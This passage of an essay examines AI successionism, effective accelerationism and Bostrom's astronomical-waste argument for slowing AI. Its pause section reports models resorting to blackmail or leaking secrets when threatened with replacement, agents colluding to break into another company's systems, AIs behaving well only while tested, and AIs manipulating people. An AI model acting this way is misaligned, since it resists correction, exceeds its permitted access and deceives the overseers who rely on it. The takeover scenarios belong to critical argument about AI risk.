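The successors might be AIs or humans augmented with AI. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first is weaker than it looks. The world has no single government, yet no country has set out to clone people in the three decades since Dolly the sheep was cloned. AI offers far larger rewards than cloning, so the comparison shows only that restraint is possible without a world government. The argument also doesn't specify when succession will happen, so a person could accept every step and still prefer that succession take 200 years.

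Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or dread them as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is not enough reason to welcome them, since Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a generation of them. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel's answer, that parents teach honesty without first solving moral philosophy, seems right.

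Sutton said in the same conversation that change should be voluntary, but Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying elsewhere that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and, like Verdon, warned against centralized control based on fear.

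Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organizes meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. In his essays he requires that it be conscious and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. Kulveit quotes him as writing that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life". At his symposium in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", as Sigal Samuel reported in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

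Human survival does not matter to Nick Land, who wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In a 1993 essay he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence, a line that d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, writes that Land has always wanted to undermine human narcissism, the habit of treating people as the centre of reality. By Lê's account, Land hoped around 1988 that revolution against capitalism would do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better, because a superintelligence would show how limited human thought is. In a later passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) reproduces, Lê writes that Land finds the end of humanity "joyous" and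 is committed only to an "inhuman" knowledge of reality.

### Where effective accelerationists stand

Verdon and Bayeslord are closer to Moravec than to Land. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say e/acc differs from transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, in having no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". They never make human survival a condition of success. Because they value consciousness, though, killing eight billion conscious people would be a loss on their own terms unless at least as much consciousness took their place.

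At the end of 2023, Verdon told Lex Fridman that he expected augmented people to live alongside machines with no tie to biology. This forecast of coexistence should count against reading the *Notes* as a plan for extinction. However, predicting that people will survive does not commit him to slowing AI if their survival looks doubtful.

Many effective accelerationists are not successionists. The *Notes* attribute post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)". Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and that the union of technology and capitalism may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Lê quotes him to show how far the movement has drifted from Land. By contrast, Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes Land's followers in San Francisco asking whether to bring on an AI takeover as fast as possible. Andreessen would regard human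 extinction as the defeat of everything he hopes for from AI, so he cannot use successionism to dismiss the risk and has to argue that it is small or that slowing down would not reduce it.

### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit, who works on AI safety, thinks that successionist ideas spread because they relieve a painful conflict. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and most also want to see themselves as good. They may grieve that machines will outdo the work they are proud of, and they were brought up to believe that technology makes life better. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves these tensions by making the builder a hero, on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. Kulveit argues that people assemble such stories from ideas already in circulation, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice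 towards other species, and the belief that progress is unstoppable. One of his examples is a passage from the *Notes* about dissipative adaptation.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that the essay explains why people hold a belief without addressing whether it is true. A similar explanation could be given for people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they possess a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism, and that in subjects as hard as ethics people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything. His reply makes the explanation more plausible, but it is still a conjecture, since he offers no survey or experiment. It does make a testable prediction, that people socially closer to the development of AGI feel more pressure to adopt such views. Even if the prediction holds, successionism needs an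 answer on its merits, because a comforting belief can be true.

### Would unconscious minds lose?

Much depends on whether the successors would be conscious. Verdon and Bayeslord predict that competition will eliminate "zombie" intelligences, which act intelligently but experience nothing. Thermodynamics does not imply this, so the prediction needs separate evidence.

Philosophers often use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a conscious person would. Competition could never eliminate such a being, because selection acts on what things do. For the founders to be right, consciousness must improve performance in some way that an unconscious machine cannot match at the same cost. Showing this would take at least three things:

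- a test of which machines are conscious that does not rely on what they say, since a system trained on human writing will have learned how people talk about their feelings;
- a comparison between conscious and unconscious systems that have the same resources and face the same tasks;
- evidence that any advantage carries over to the markets and conflicts in which such machines would compete.

Nobody has an accepted test, so nobody can yet make the comparison.

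Some evidence from biology indirectly supports the founders' view. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and consciousness would probably not have persisted through evolution if it used a lot of energy without being useful. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view. They can still point to objects there more accurately than chance, but much less accurately than people with normal sight. Awareness, or something that goes with it, seems to help humans see. But that might only be how brains made of neurons happen to work. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and hardly anyone thinks it was conscious.

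Competition could even remove consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an economy in which uploaded minds hand over more and more work to specialized programs because whole minds cost more to run. If none of the programs is conscious and the whole minds eventually disappear, the result is a society of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", which he calls a Disneyland without children. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it has no more experimental support than the founders' prediction. But in his scenario, selection for efficiency, the mechanism the founders rely on, leads to the opposite result.

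The founders might instead rely on their other suggestion, that consciousness arises automatically once intelligence passes a certain scale. In that case highly intelligent zombies could not exist, so competition would have none to eliminate. But this too is only a conjecture, and relying on it means giving up the argument from evolution.

Even if conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones in the long run, the competition has to last long enough for that to happen. An unconscious AI that killed everyone and stopped anybody from building a rival would have no conscious competitors.

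### Three ways to lose the world

The four views come apart when applied to particular ways in which machines might take over.

| View | Peaceful handover by consent | Violent takeover by conscious AI | Takeover by unconscious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge or coexist | Acceptable if people keep a secure place | Disaster | Disaster |
| AIs as descendants (Moravec, Sutton) | Good | Conflicts with Sutton's wish for voluntary change | Unclear, since Sutton's four steps concern only intelligence |
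| Worthy successor (Faggella) | Good if the AI is worthy | Depends on whether a killer could be worthy | Disaster |
| Human survival beside the point (Land) | Acceptable, but consent is unnecessary | Acceptable | Acceptable if intelligence continues |

A peaceful handover is the easiest case to defend because it need not involve anybody's death. Torres describes a scenario called "AI 2040", by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AIs and live on in comfort. In a more extreme version, every living person might freely decide to have no children and leave the world to machines. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to say who would be wronged. Kulveit objects that people alive today have no right to decide this for all potential future humans. His objection needs something like the total view, or a duty to keep humanity going for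 its own sake, because people who never exist have no complaints of their own.

That consent would be hard to get. Torres claims that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a handover to superintelligence. Torres cites no survey, and the true figure must be lower, but Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that he too knows he is in a small minority. Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. Someone who accepts something only because he thinks it is unstoppable has not consented to it. For the same reason, Sutton's wish for voluntary change fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it.

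AI may also be able to manipulate people into agreeing to succession. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. Getting informed agreement from billions of people would take years of argument, which would leave enough time to find out what the machines are like. The most defensible form of succession therefore requires patience, so a successionist who cares about consent has a reason to support a slowdown.

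The second case is a violent takeover by conscious AI. Someone who holds the total view could in principle decide that a vast and happy machine civilization outweighs eight billion deaths. On a person-affecting view, almost nothing could make up for those deaths, because the people killed gain nothing from the happiness of others. But even on the total view, the killing would be evidence that the machine civilization would go badly. An AI that exterminates conscious beings for their resources cares little about conscious beings, and there is no reason to expect it to treat the minds it creates any better. An accelerationist could reply that many decent societies began with conquest, but those societies usually improved because some of the conquered survived to protest and some of the conquerors listened. An AI that killed everyone would leave no survivors to protest, and perhaps no conquerors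 willing to listen.

In the third case, an unconscious AI takes over and spreads through the galaxy. For Verdon, who wants to spread consciousness, this would be as complete a loss as an empty universe. His argument therefore depends heavily on the zombie claim, since it is the only thing that separates his best outcome from his worst.

### Evolution and the charge of speciesism

Verdon and Bayeslord also appeal to humanity's origins, writing in the *Notes* that human intelligence and civilization would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". This is true, but both branches of a fork can survive, as humans and chimpanzees have since splitting from a common ancestor. The comparison supports letting a new kind of mind develop alongside people much more than it supports letting that mind replace them.

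Sutton suggested a closer parallel when he asked Patel whether people might be like the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were a separate branch that died out within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, leaving a little of their DNA in people alive today. A Neanderthal who foresaw this would have had good reason to object, even knowing what modern humans would achieve. People are glad that their ancestors did not prevent them from existing, but anyone alive could say the same, including the descendants of conquerors.

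Successionists also charge their opponents with speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in the 1970s to describe discounting an animal's suffering merely because of its species. By Musk's account, Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans over digital minds. The charge has some force, because if a machine can suffer, it is hard to see why its suffering should matter less because it runs on silicon. Kulveit, who rejects successionism, also thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical.

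But equal concern for AIs does not mean that they should inherit the Earth. People can give up pork out of concern for pigs without thinking that pigs should take control from humans. Equal concern would forbid cruelty to conscious machines as well as the killing of people by machines.

Faggella needs a stronger claim than equality between humans and machines. Kulveit quotes him as hoping for a being "above man as man is above rodents", a comparison that is not reassuring given how people treat rodents. Faggella can argue that ranking minds by ability is fairer than ranking them by species. But people do not decide who has a right to live by comparing intelligence, and hardly anyone would let a cleverer neighbour take their house.

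Critics of successionism can defend attachment to humanity without claiming that humans are the best possible beings. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought it fair to ask anyone who sided with them, "Which side are you on?" Parents love their own children without believing them superior to everyone else's, and most people accept such loyalty as long as it does not excuse harming other children. Loyalty to humanity could likewise justify refusing to be replaced by machines, but not mistreating them.

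A defender of succession, commenting on *Alignment and succession*, said they would happily replace many poorer forests with a wonderful artificial one, but not all of them, because variety has value too. By that reasoning, the universe might be better with some machine civilizations, but it would be worse without humans. Unlike trees, people can also say whether they want to make room for machines.

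Like the founders, who draw a comparison with belief in an Earth-centred universe, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) invokes Copernicus, but with more concern. It describes a "Copernican crisis of humanism" and looks for a moral outlook that can meet this crisis without giving up human agency. The original Copernican discovery is less troubling than this suggests, since learning that the Earth is not at the centre gave nobody a reason to abandon the Earth.

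### Deciding before anyone knows

Kulveit thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the succession likely to happen by default would be good. The modest claim is plausible. If people chose to create a conscious, kind and curious civilization of machines and were glad to leave the stars to it, that would be hard to call a tragedy. But only the bolder claim gives anyone a reason not to worry about building AI quickly.

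Uncertainty about AI minds makes the bolder claim especially hard to support. Nobody knows whether an AI that spoke movingly of its inner life would have one, or whether that life would be pleasant. Kulveit argues that people do not yet understand consciousness, meaning or value well enough to make a decision that could destroy all three. He would rather humanity became much wiser before deciding on any handover.

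Uncertainty about AI consciousness also endangers the machines, because if today's methods can produce AIs that suffer, companies could build billions of them before anyone can tell. A slowdown could reduce both dangers by giving researchers time to study consciousness before companies create large numbers of possibly conscious systems and before those systems gain power that people cannot take back.

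An accelerationist can answer that philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries, so waiting for certainty would mean waiting forever. That is a fair objection to demanding proof, but a weaker one to a pause that has a definite length or ends when researchers can at least rule out the most worrying possibilities. People who wait can still build a worthy successor later, if one is possible, but nobody will be left to take the world back if they hand it to an unworthy one.

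## Astronomical waste and Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Waiting to find out what the machines are like wastes energy, because the stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. Nick Bostrom tried to estimate the loss from such delays in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The title refers to the value lost when people put off expanding into space and leave its resources unused. In the first half, Bostrom argues that this loss is enormous, and an accelerationist could agree with nearly all of his argument there. In the second half, he concludes that people should put safety ahead of speed.

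### Counting the lives

An advanced civilization could use the energy of the stars to support people living worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimates how many by considering only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. A bigger region would give a bigger number, but another civilization would be more likely to have already settled parts of it.

His calculation needs three figures. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The number of human minds that the supercluster could run at once is therefore

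(10¹³ × 10⁴²) / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. The figure for computing power is the least reliable of the three. It comes from an unpublished 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, or some 4,000 times the Earth's present population.

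Bostrom rejected a larger estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives or more per century, based directly on the rate at which the supercluster's entropy increases. Bostrom objected that this treats all of the lost order as usable, when no known technology comes close to using it.

### What the estimate assumes about value

Bostrom addresses utilitarians, who judge actions by how much welfare they produce. He assumes the total view, and that a life matters just as much no matter when it is lived or how many other people exist.

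Bostrom says the waste remains enormous even under weaker assumptions, so long as one important part of what matters keeps adding up as the population grows. Welfare might include friendship, beauty or noble character as well as pleasure. Some goods, such as cultural variety, might add less and less value with each increase in population.

He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to, and if most of the minds were miserable workers, delay would be good because it would mean less suffering. The assumption is reasonable for a civilization that cares about its members, which is another reason to consider what kind of civilization begins the settlement.

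### Why vast stakes favour safety

If delay were the only way to lose these lives, bringing colonization forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But people could also lose all of them at once, through extinction or some other existential catastrophe. Suppose that colonization eventually happens with probability p, that the resources are usable for T years, and that a delay of d years wastes the first d of them. If V is the value of using them for the whole period, the expected value is

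p × V × (1 − d / T)

V multiplies everything else, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds or 10²³. The choice depends on whether the delay raises p by a larger proportion than it shortens the usable time.

Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The formula gives about that figure when T is one billion years and success is otherwise almost certain, since 1 per cent of a billion is 10 million. If success is less certain, the acceptable delay is longer. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent would justify waiting nearly 20 million years.

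A five-year pause, again assuming a billion usable years, would lose five billionths of the total. On the biological estimate, a billion years would hold 10³⁰ lives, so the pause would lose 5 × 10²¹ of them, about 600 billion times the Earth's present population. One extra percentage point of survival would add 10²⁸ expected lives, two million times as many. The expected gain would equal the loss if the pause raised the chance of success by one in 200 million.

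For this reason Bostrom tells standard utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on *Astronomical waste* similarly estimates that a decade's delay might lose a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth on average. The entry also points out that many writers use Bostrom's phrase for the loss of a future that never happens, for instance because an asteroid kills everyone. This usage blurs the difference between delay and permanent loss, on which his conclusion depends.

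Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. Extinction removes all the area after the date it happens. A delay shifts the curve to the right, and whether that loses any value depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

In Bostrom's argument, stars burn out whatever a civilization does, so a late start leaves less time. But Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), considers a civilization that ends because of something it invents. If all progress comes a year sooner, so does the fatal invention, and the civilization loses a year at today's quality of life. Slowing everything down would then cause no overall loss. Ord does not claim to know which kind of ending is likelier. He adds that if the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a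 chance of just over 10 per cent that the end date is fixed is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile on average.

### How much space slips out of reach each year

Cosmic expansion gives accelerationists another reason to hurry. Because the expansion is speeding up, even light leaving now will never reach the furthest galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything more than 16.5 billion light years away is already beyond our influence. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same boundary and adds that most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field lie outside it.

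Measured against the galaxies themselves, the boundary moves inwards by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost each year is about

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. It means losing about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion, or thousands of stars every second. The table gives his figures for longer delays, with a row for five years at the same rate.

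| Delay in setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 0.0000001% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

This barely changes Bostrom's result. A five-year pause loses about six billionths of the total instead of five, so to be worthwhile it has to raise the chance of success by one in 170 million instead of one in 200 million. His original estimate does not change, because it covers only our own supercluster. On Ord's figures, a ship near light speed will still be able to reach the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away at the supercluster's centre, if it leaves within about the next 100 billion years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore sees no case for a "grand strategy of haste".

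Waiting can increase the number of galaxies a civilization reaches if it leads to faster ships. The volume it can settle grows with the cube of its top speed, so ships that travel at 51 per cent of light speed instead of 50 can reach 6 per cent more galaxies. That gain would make up for a delay of roughly 300 million years. Ord adds that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved what people did in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

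The starlight itself may be a small loss. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Nobody knows how to build a power station around a black hole, but a civilization that learned to do it could get far more energy from the remaining matter than had escaped as starlight before it arrived.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. This assumption is less secure than when Ord wrote, because the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is changing. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) puts the combined evidence at more than three sigma, and *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts it at three to four sigma. At three sigma, chance alone would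 produce a signal that strong about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for five sigma before they claim a discovery.

If the signs are right, there may be less need to hurry. The outcome depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has a w of −1. If w rose above −1/3 for good, expansion would stop accelerating and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. In the model that *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) fits to the data, w climbs to large positive values in the future. However, the paper calls this behaviour odd and explores alternatives without it, and a model fitted to past expansion is unreliable for predicting the next 100 billion years.

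A w that stayed below −1 would be worse, because expansion would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart. But if w were −1.1, near the edge of what measurements allowed when Ord wrote, that would be more than 100 billion years away. None of these possibilities gives a civilization a reason to worry about a five-year delay.

### Where Bostrom and effective accelerationists differ

Bostrom agrees with Verdon and Bayeslord on many points, including that most free energy lies beyond the solar system and that civilization should go and use it. The table compares his premises with those in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and Verdon's later interview.

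| | Bostrom in 2003 | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| What is valuable | Worthwhile lives | Capturing energy and increasing intelligence; in the interview, also a larger population |
| Whether future beings count | Yes, equally, on the total view | Yes; Verdon speaks of responsibility to future humans |
| Whether scale matters | Yes, in proportion to the number of good lives | Yes, as "grander and grander scales" of energy use |
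| How risk enters | As a probability of losing everything | Chiefly as the danger of stagnation and central control |

When a star shines on empty planets, Bostrom counts the entropy it produces as a loss, because nobody benefits. But *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* holds that the universe favours producing more entropy, and that the movement should embrace this tendency. Verdon and Bayeslord do say that energy should end up as "utility", and they write of utility to civilization as a whole. If a civilization gains only when its conscious members do, their view is close to Bostrom's, and his arithmetic applies to it too.

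It would require them to put a number on p. The only catastrophe they warn of in the *Notes* is stasis; they call keeping civilization in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". That is a good reason not to stop for ever, but no reason to object to a five-year delay. Bostrom would also oppose stopping for ever, because by his definition a civilization that never expands has suffered an existential catastrophe.

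Verdon told Fridman that civilization is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the risk from AI. But to reject a five-year pause because of the stars it would waste, he would have to be confident that it would not improve humanity's chances by even one in 200 million, and someone who thinks the future is unpredictable cannot be that confident. It would be better to argue that a pause would increase the danger, but that depends on politics and technology, not the size of the cosmos. Bostrom returned to the case for speed in 2026.

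### Objections to the premises

Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the starting point, because on that view nobody is worse off for never having been born, so 10³⁸ missing lives are no loss. A policy on AI also can't do much for particular future people, since any large change in history alters who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Bostrom accepts that, on this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people already here, by about 40 years each on his estimate. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would not outweigh every other concern.

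Bostrom also allows that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, if medicine could stop ageing. Speed would then matter a great deal to them, and they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. This strengthens the case for haste, but an accelerationist who relies on it has to argue from the interests of people who are sick or old today, as Andreessen does, and can no longer appeal to the trillions who might live around other stars.

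Discounting weakens the conclusion more. If a benefit counts for 1 per cent less with each year of waiting, a five-year delay reduces the future's value by nearly 5 per cent. That loss is ten million times larger than in the undiscounted example, and the delay would have to raise the chance of survival by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. In general, a discount rate of r per year has much the same effect as shortening the usable period to 1/r years, which is a century in this example.

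But at that rate a life lived 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, so the distant galaxies are worth almost nothing. An accelerationist who uses discounting to argue that delay is a great loss must therefore give up most of the value of cosmic expansion. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since future people will probably be richer, but these reasons do not show that a person's pain or joy matters less because of its date. Ord says that a case for progress that depends on such discounting is a matter of impatience and takes from the future to benefit the present. Bostrom thinks his view can hold under some discounting, though he concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

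Other critics distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast value. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If 10³⁸ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them seems to outweigh any ordinary good. By the same reasoning, a stranger could demand your savings by promising a big enough reward. The objection is strong against someone who claims that a donation matters more than feeding the hungry because it might slightly alter the fate of the galaxy. It is much weaker against a government pause that might lower the risk by a percentage point, since engineers don't ignore a 1 per cent chance of disaster when they build a bridge. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

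One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, describes a society of a hundred billion free and happy people at peace on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would trade that society for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, however many galaxies it filled. If value levels off, the astronomical numbers matter much less and settling the next galaxy is less urgent, but extinction would still lose nearly all possible value. The essay nevertheless treats the case for a limit as too weak to support a general rule.

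Its main target is Bostrom's advice to minimize existential risk above all. It imagines a world government that would cut the chance of extinction by terrorists from 1 per cent to zero, but would make civilization 5 per cent worse at every later date by restricting freedom and variety. If the best future is worth 1, the gain and the loss are:

- from greater safety: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- from a worse future: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

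The world government makes the future worth 0.04 less, yet Bostrom's rule recommends it, because a permanent loss of 5 per cent is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Verdon, who fears that safety measures will become lasting control, could use this example. It would count against a pause that left such control behind, but not against one that ended on time. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international agreements to postpone AGI among the ways to improve the long-term future, because they would give people more time to deliberate before decisions become permanent.

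## How cosmic stakes could still favour speed

Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic implies that a five-year delay wastes only about five billionths of the cosmic future's value. An accelerationist who favours speed on cosmic grounds therefore has to show that a slowdown would not improve the odds of reaching that future. She could argue that AI poses almost no danger, that slowing down would not reduce the danger, or that a slowdown might itself end the cosmic future by turning into permanent stagnation or tyranny. She could also accept that AI may take over but deny that this would be a loss, because machine successors would have value too.

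### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

Verdon doubts both that AI is very dangerous and that caution would help. In the introduction to their interview with him, Adams and Hoffman wrote that he thinks "doomers" are wrong and are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

He argues that the risk is low because AIs will compete for buyers, who will select well-behaved ones much as people bred dogs from wolves. He also argues that thousands of AIs with different owners would watch one another, so none could seize control unopposed.

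However, buyers can punish only the faults they notice. The people who turned wolves into dogs had thousands of years and could see which animals bit, but an AI that recognized a test could behave well until the test ended. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points to growing evidence, some of it from the AI company Anthropic, that current systems are beginning to show this kind of awareness of their situation.

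In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 leading models from several developers jobs at invented companies, then either threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets in at least some runs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into another company's systems. The 2025 scenarios were contrived, and neither case came close to ending civilization. But both count against the idea that competition has already made AIs obedient. They also suggest that AIs from rival companies can share the same faults, which would make them bad at keeping one another in check.

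Competition also increases the number of attempts to build AI. If each of ten developers independently had a 1 per cent chance of building an AI that caused a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. Verdon could reply that the other nine AIs would stop the tenth. They might if it attacked computer networks and the defenders had time to respond, but if it released a new virus, millions of people could die before anyone had a vaccine.

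An accelerationist has a better case for doubting that a slowdown would help. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, some danger comes from each new step forward and some from living with the systems that already exist. A pause stops the new steps but prolongs exposure to existing systems. The danger it adds is

w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

where w is the monthly danger from existing systems when the pause begins, δ is the length of the pause in months and m is the monthly rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If w is 0.1 per cent and m is 5 per cent, a two-year pause adds about 1.4 percentage points of danger. If research achieves nothing, it adds 2.4 points. The pause is worthwhile only if what researchers learn removes more danger afterwards than the waiting added.

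A pause by one company or country also gives its rivals time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose nearest follower is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. That time barely changes if AI's rapid takeoff would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18. But the paper set the 12-month catch-up time in advance and adjusted other figures to match it, so the 12 months is an assumption about rivals rather than a finding.

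A slowdown could even make AI more dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving while large training projects are paused. When the pause ended, developers could use all those improvements at once, and AI might advance more explosively than if it had progressed steadily. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

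These are good reasons to oppose a badly designed slowdown. But when the stakes are cosmic, even a small chance that a slowdown helps outweighs what is lost by the delay, so doubting that it would help is not enough. To prefer speed, an accelerationist must think that the ways a pause could do harm outweigh the ways it could help.

### How a pause could become permanent

Verdon's warning about a "hard cutoff", in which humanity never builds AI, could apply to a pause that never ended. Some temporary restrictions have lasted. In March 2011, after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, the German government suspended for three months its plan to extend the lives of its reactors. It then decided to phase out nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but its nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990, partly because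 regulators kept adding requirements.

AI could follow the same course if governments demanded proof of safety before lifting a pause. Nobody knows how to prove that a powerful AI is not hiding its intentions, so a government that insisted on strict proof might wait for decades. Each year of waiting would also make a sudden jump more likely when development resumed, giving officials another reason to wait.

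Bostrom describes how psychology could lead to the same result. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, people may decide "not today", like a swimmer who resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge, and they may do the same on every later date. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. By the time they grew old, others with the same preference would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant government or an international body that could set the timing for everyone.

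Some past pauses have also ended. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it restored the funding in 2017. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but began restarting them in 2015. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union broke the moratorium three years later.

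AI companies and governments expect far more from AI than anyone expected from those virus experiments, so pressure to end a pause would be strong. A fixed end date would help, because the pause would end unless legislators voted to extend it. They could still vote for one extension after another.

The nuclear comparison can also support caution. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, written as a joke, makes the serious point that accidents such as Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power. An accelerationist thinking more than a few years ahead might therefore accept safety measures now, to avoid a disaster that frightens governments into a much longer slowdown. The post overstates the case when it claims that rushing "virtually guarantees" such a disaster. It also leaves out the high cost of building nuclear plants, though some of that cost came from rules that followed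 accidents. Even so, the risk of a backlash is a reason for caution for anyone who fears an endless pause.

### Enforcement and the danger of tyranny

A lasting pause would get harder to enforce. The price of computing power has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a treaty made chips ten times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would also let people train the same AI with fewer chips. Eventually a small group might be able to build a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, and the only way to stop every such group might be to watch everyone. This is the best support for Verdon's fear that safety could become an excuse for tyranny.

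But the difficulty of enforcing a pause also makes an endless one less likely. People would have to accept worldwide surveillance for ever, and if they refused, somebody would eventually break the ban. Governments have not even managed to abolish tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards than AI would. The accelerationist therefore cannot treat permanent stagnation and failed enforcement as equally likely results of the same pause, because the pause is less likely to be permanent if enforcement is likely to fail.

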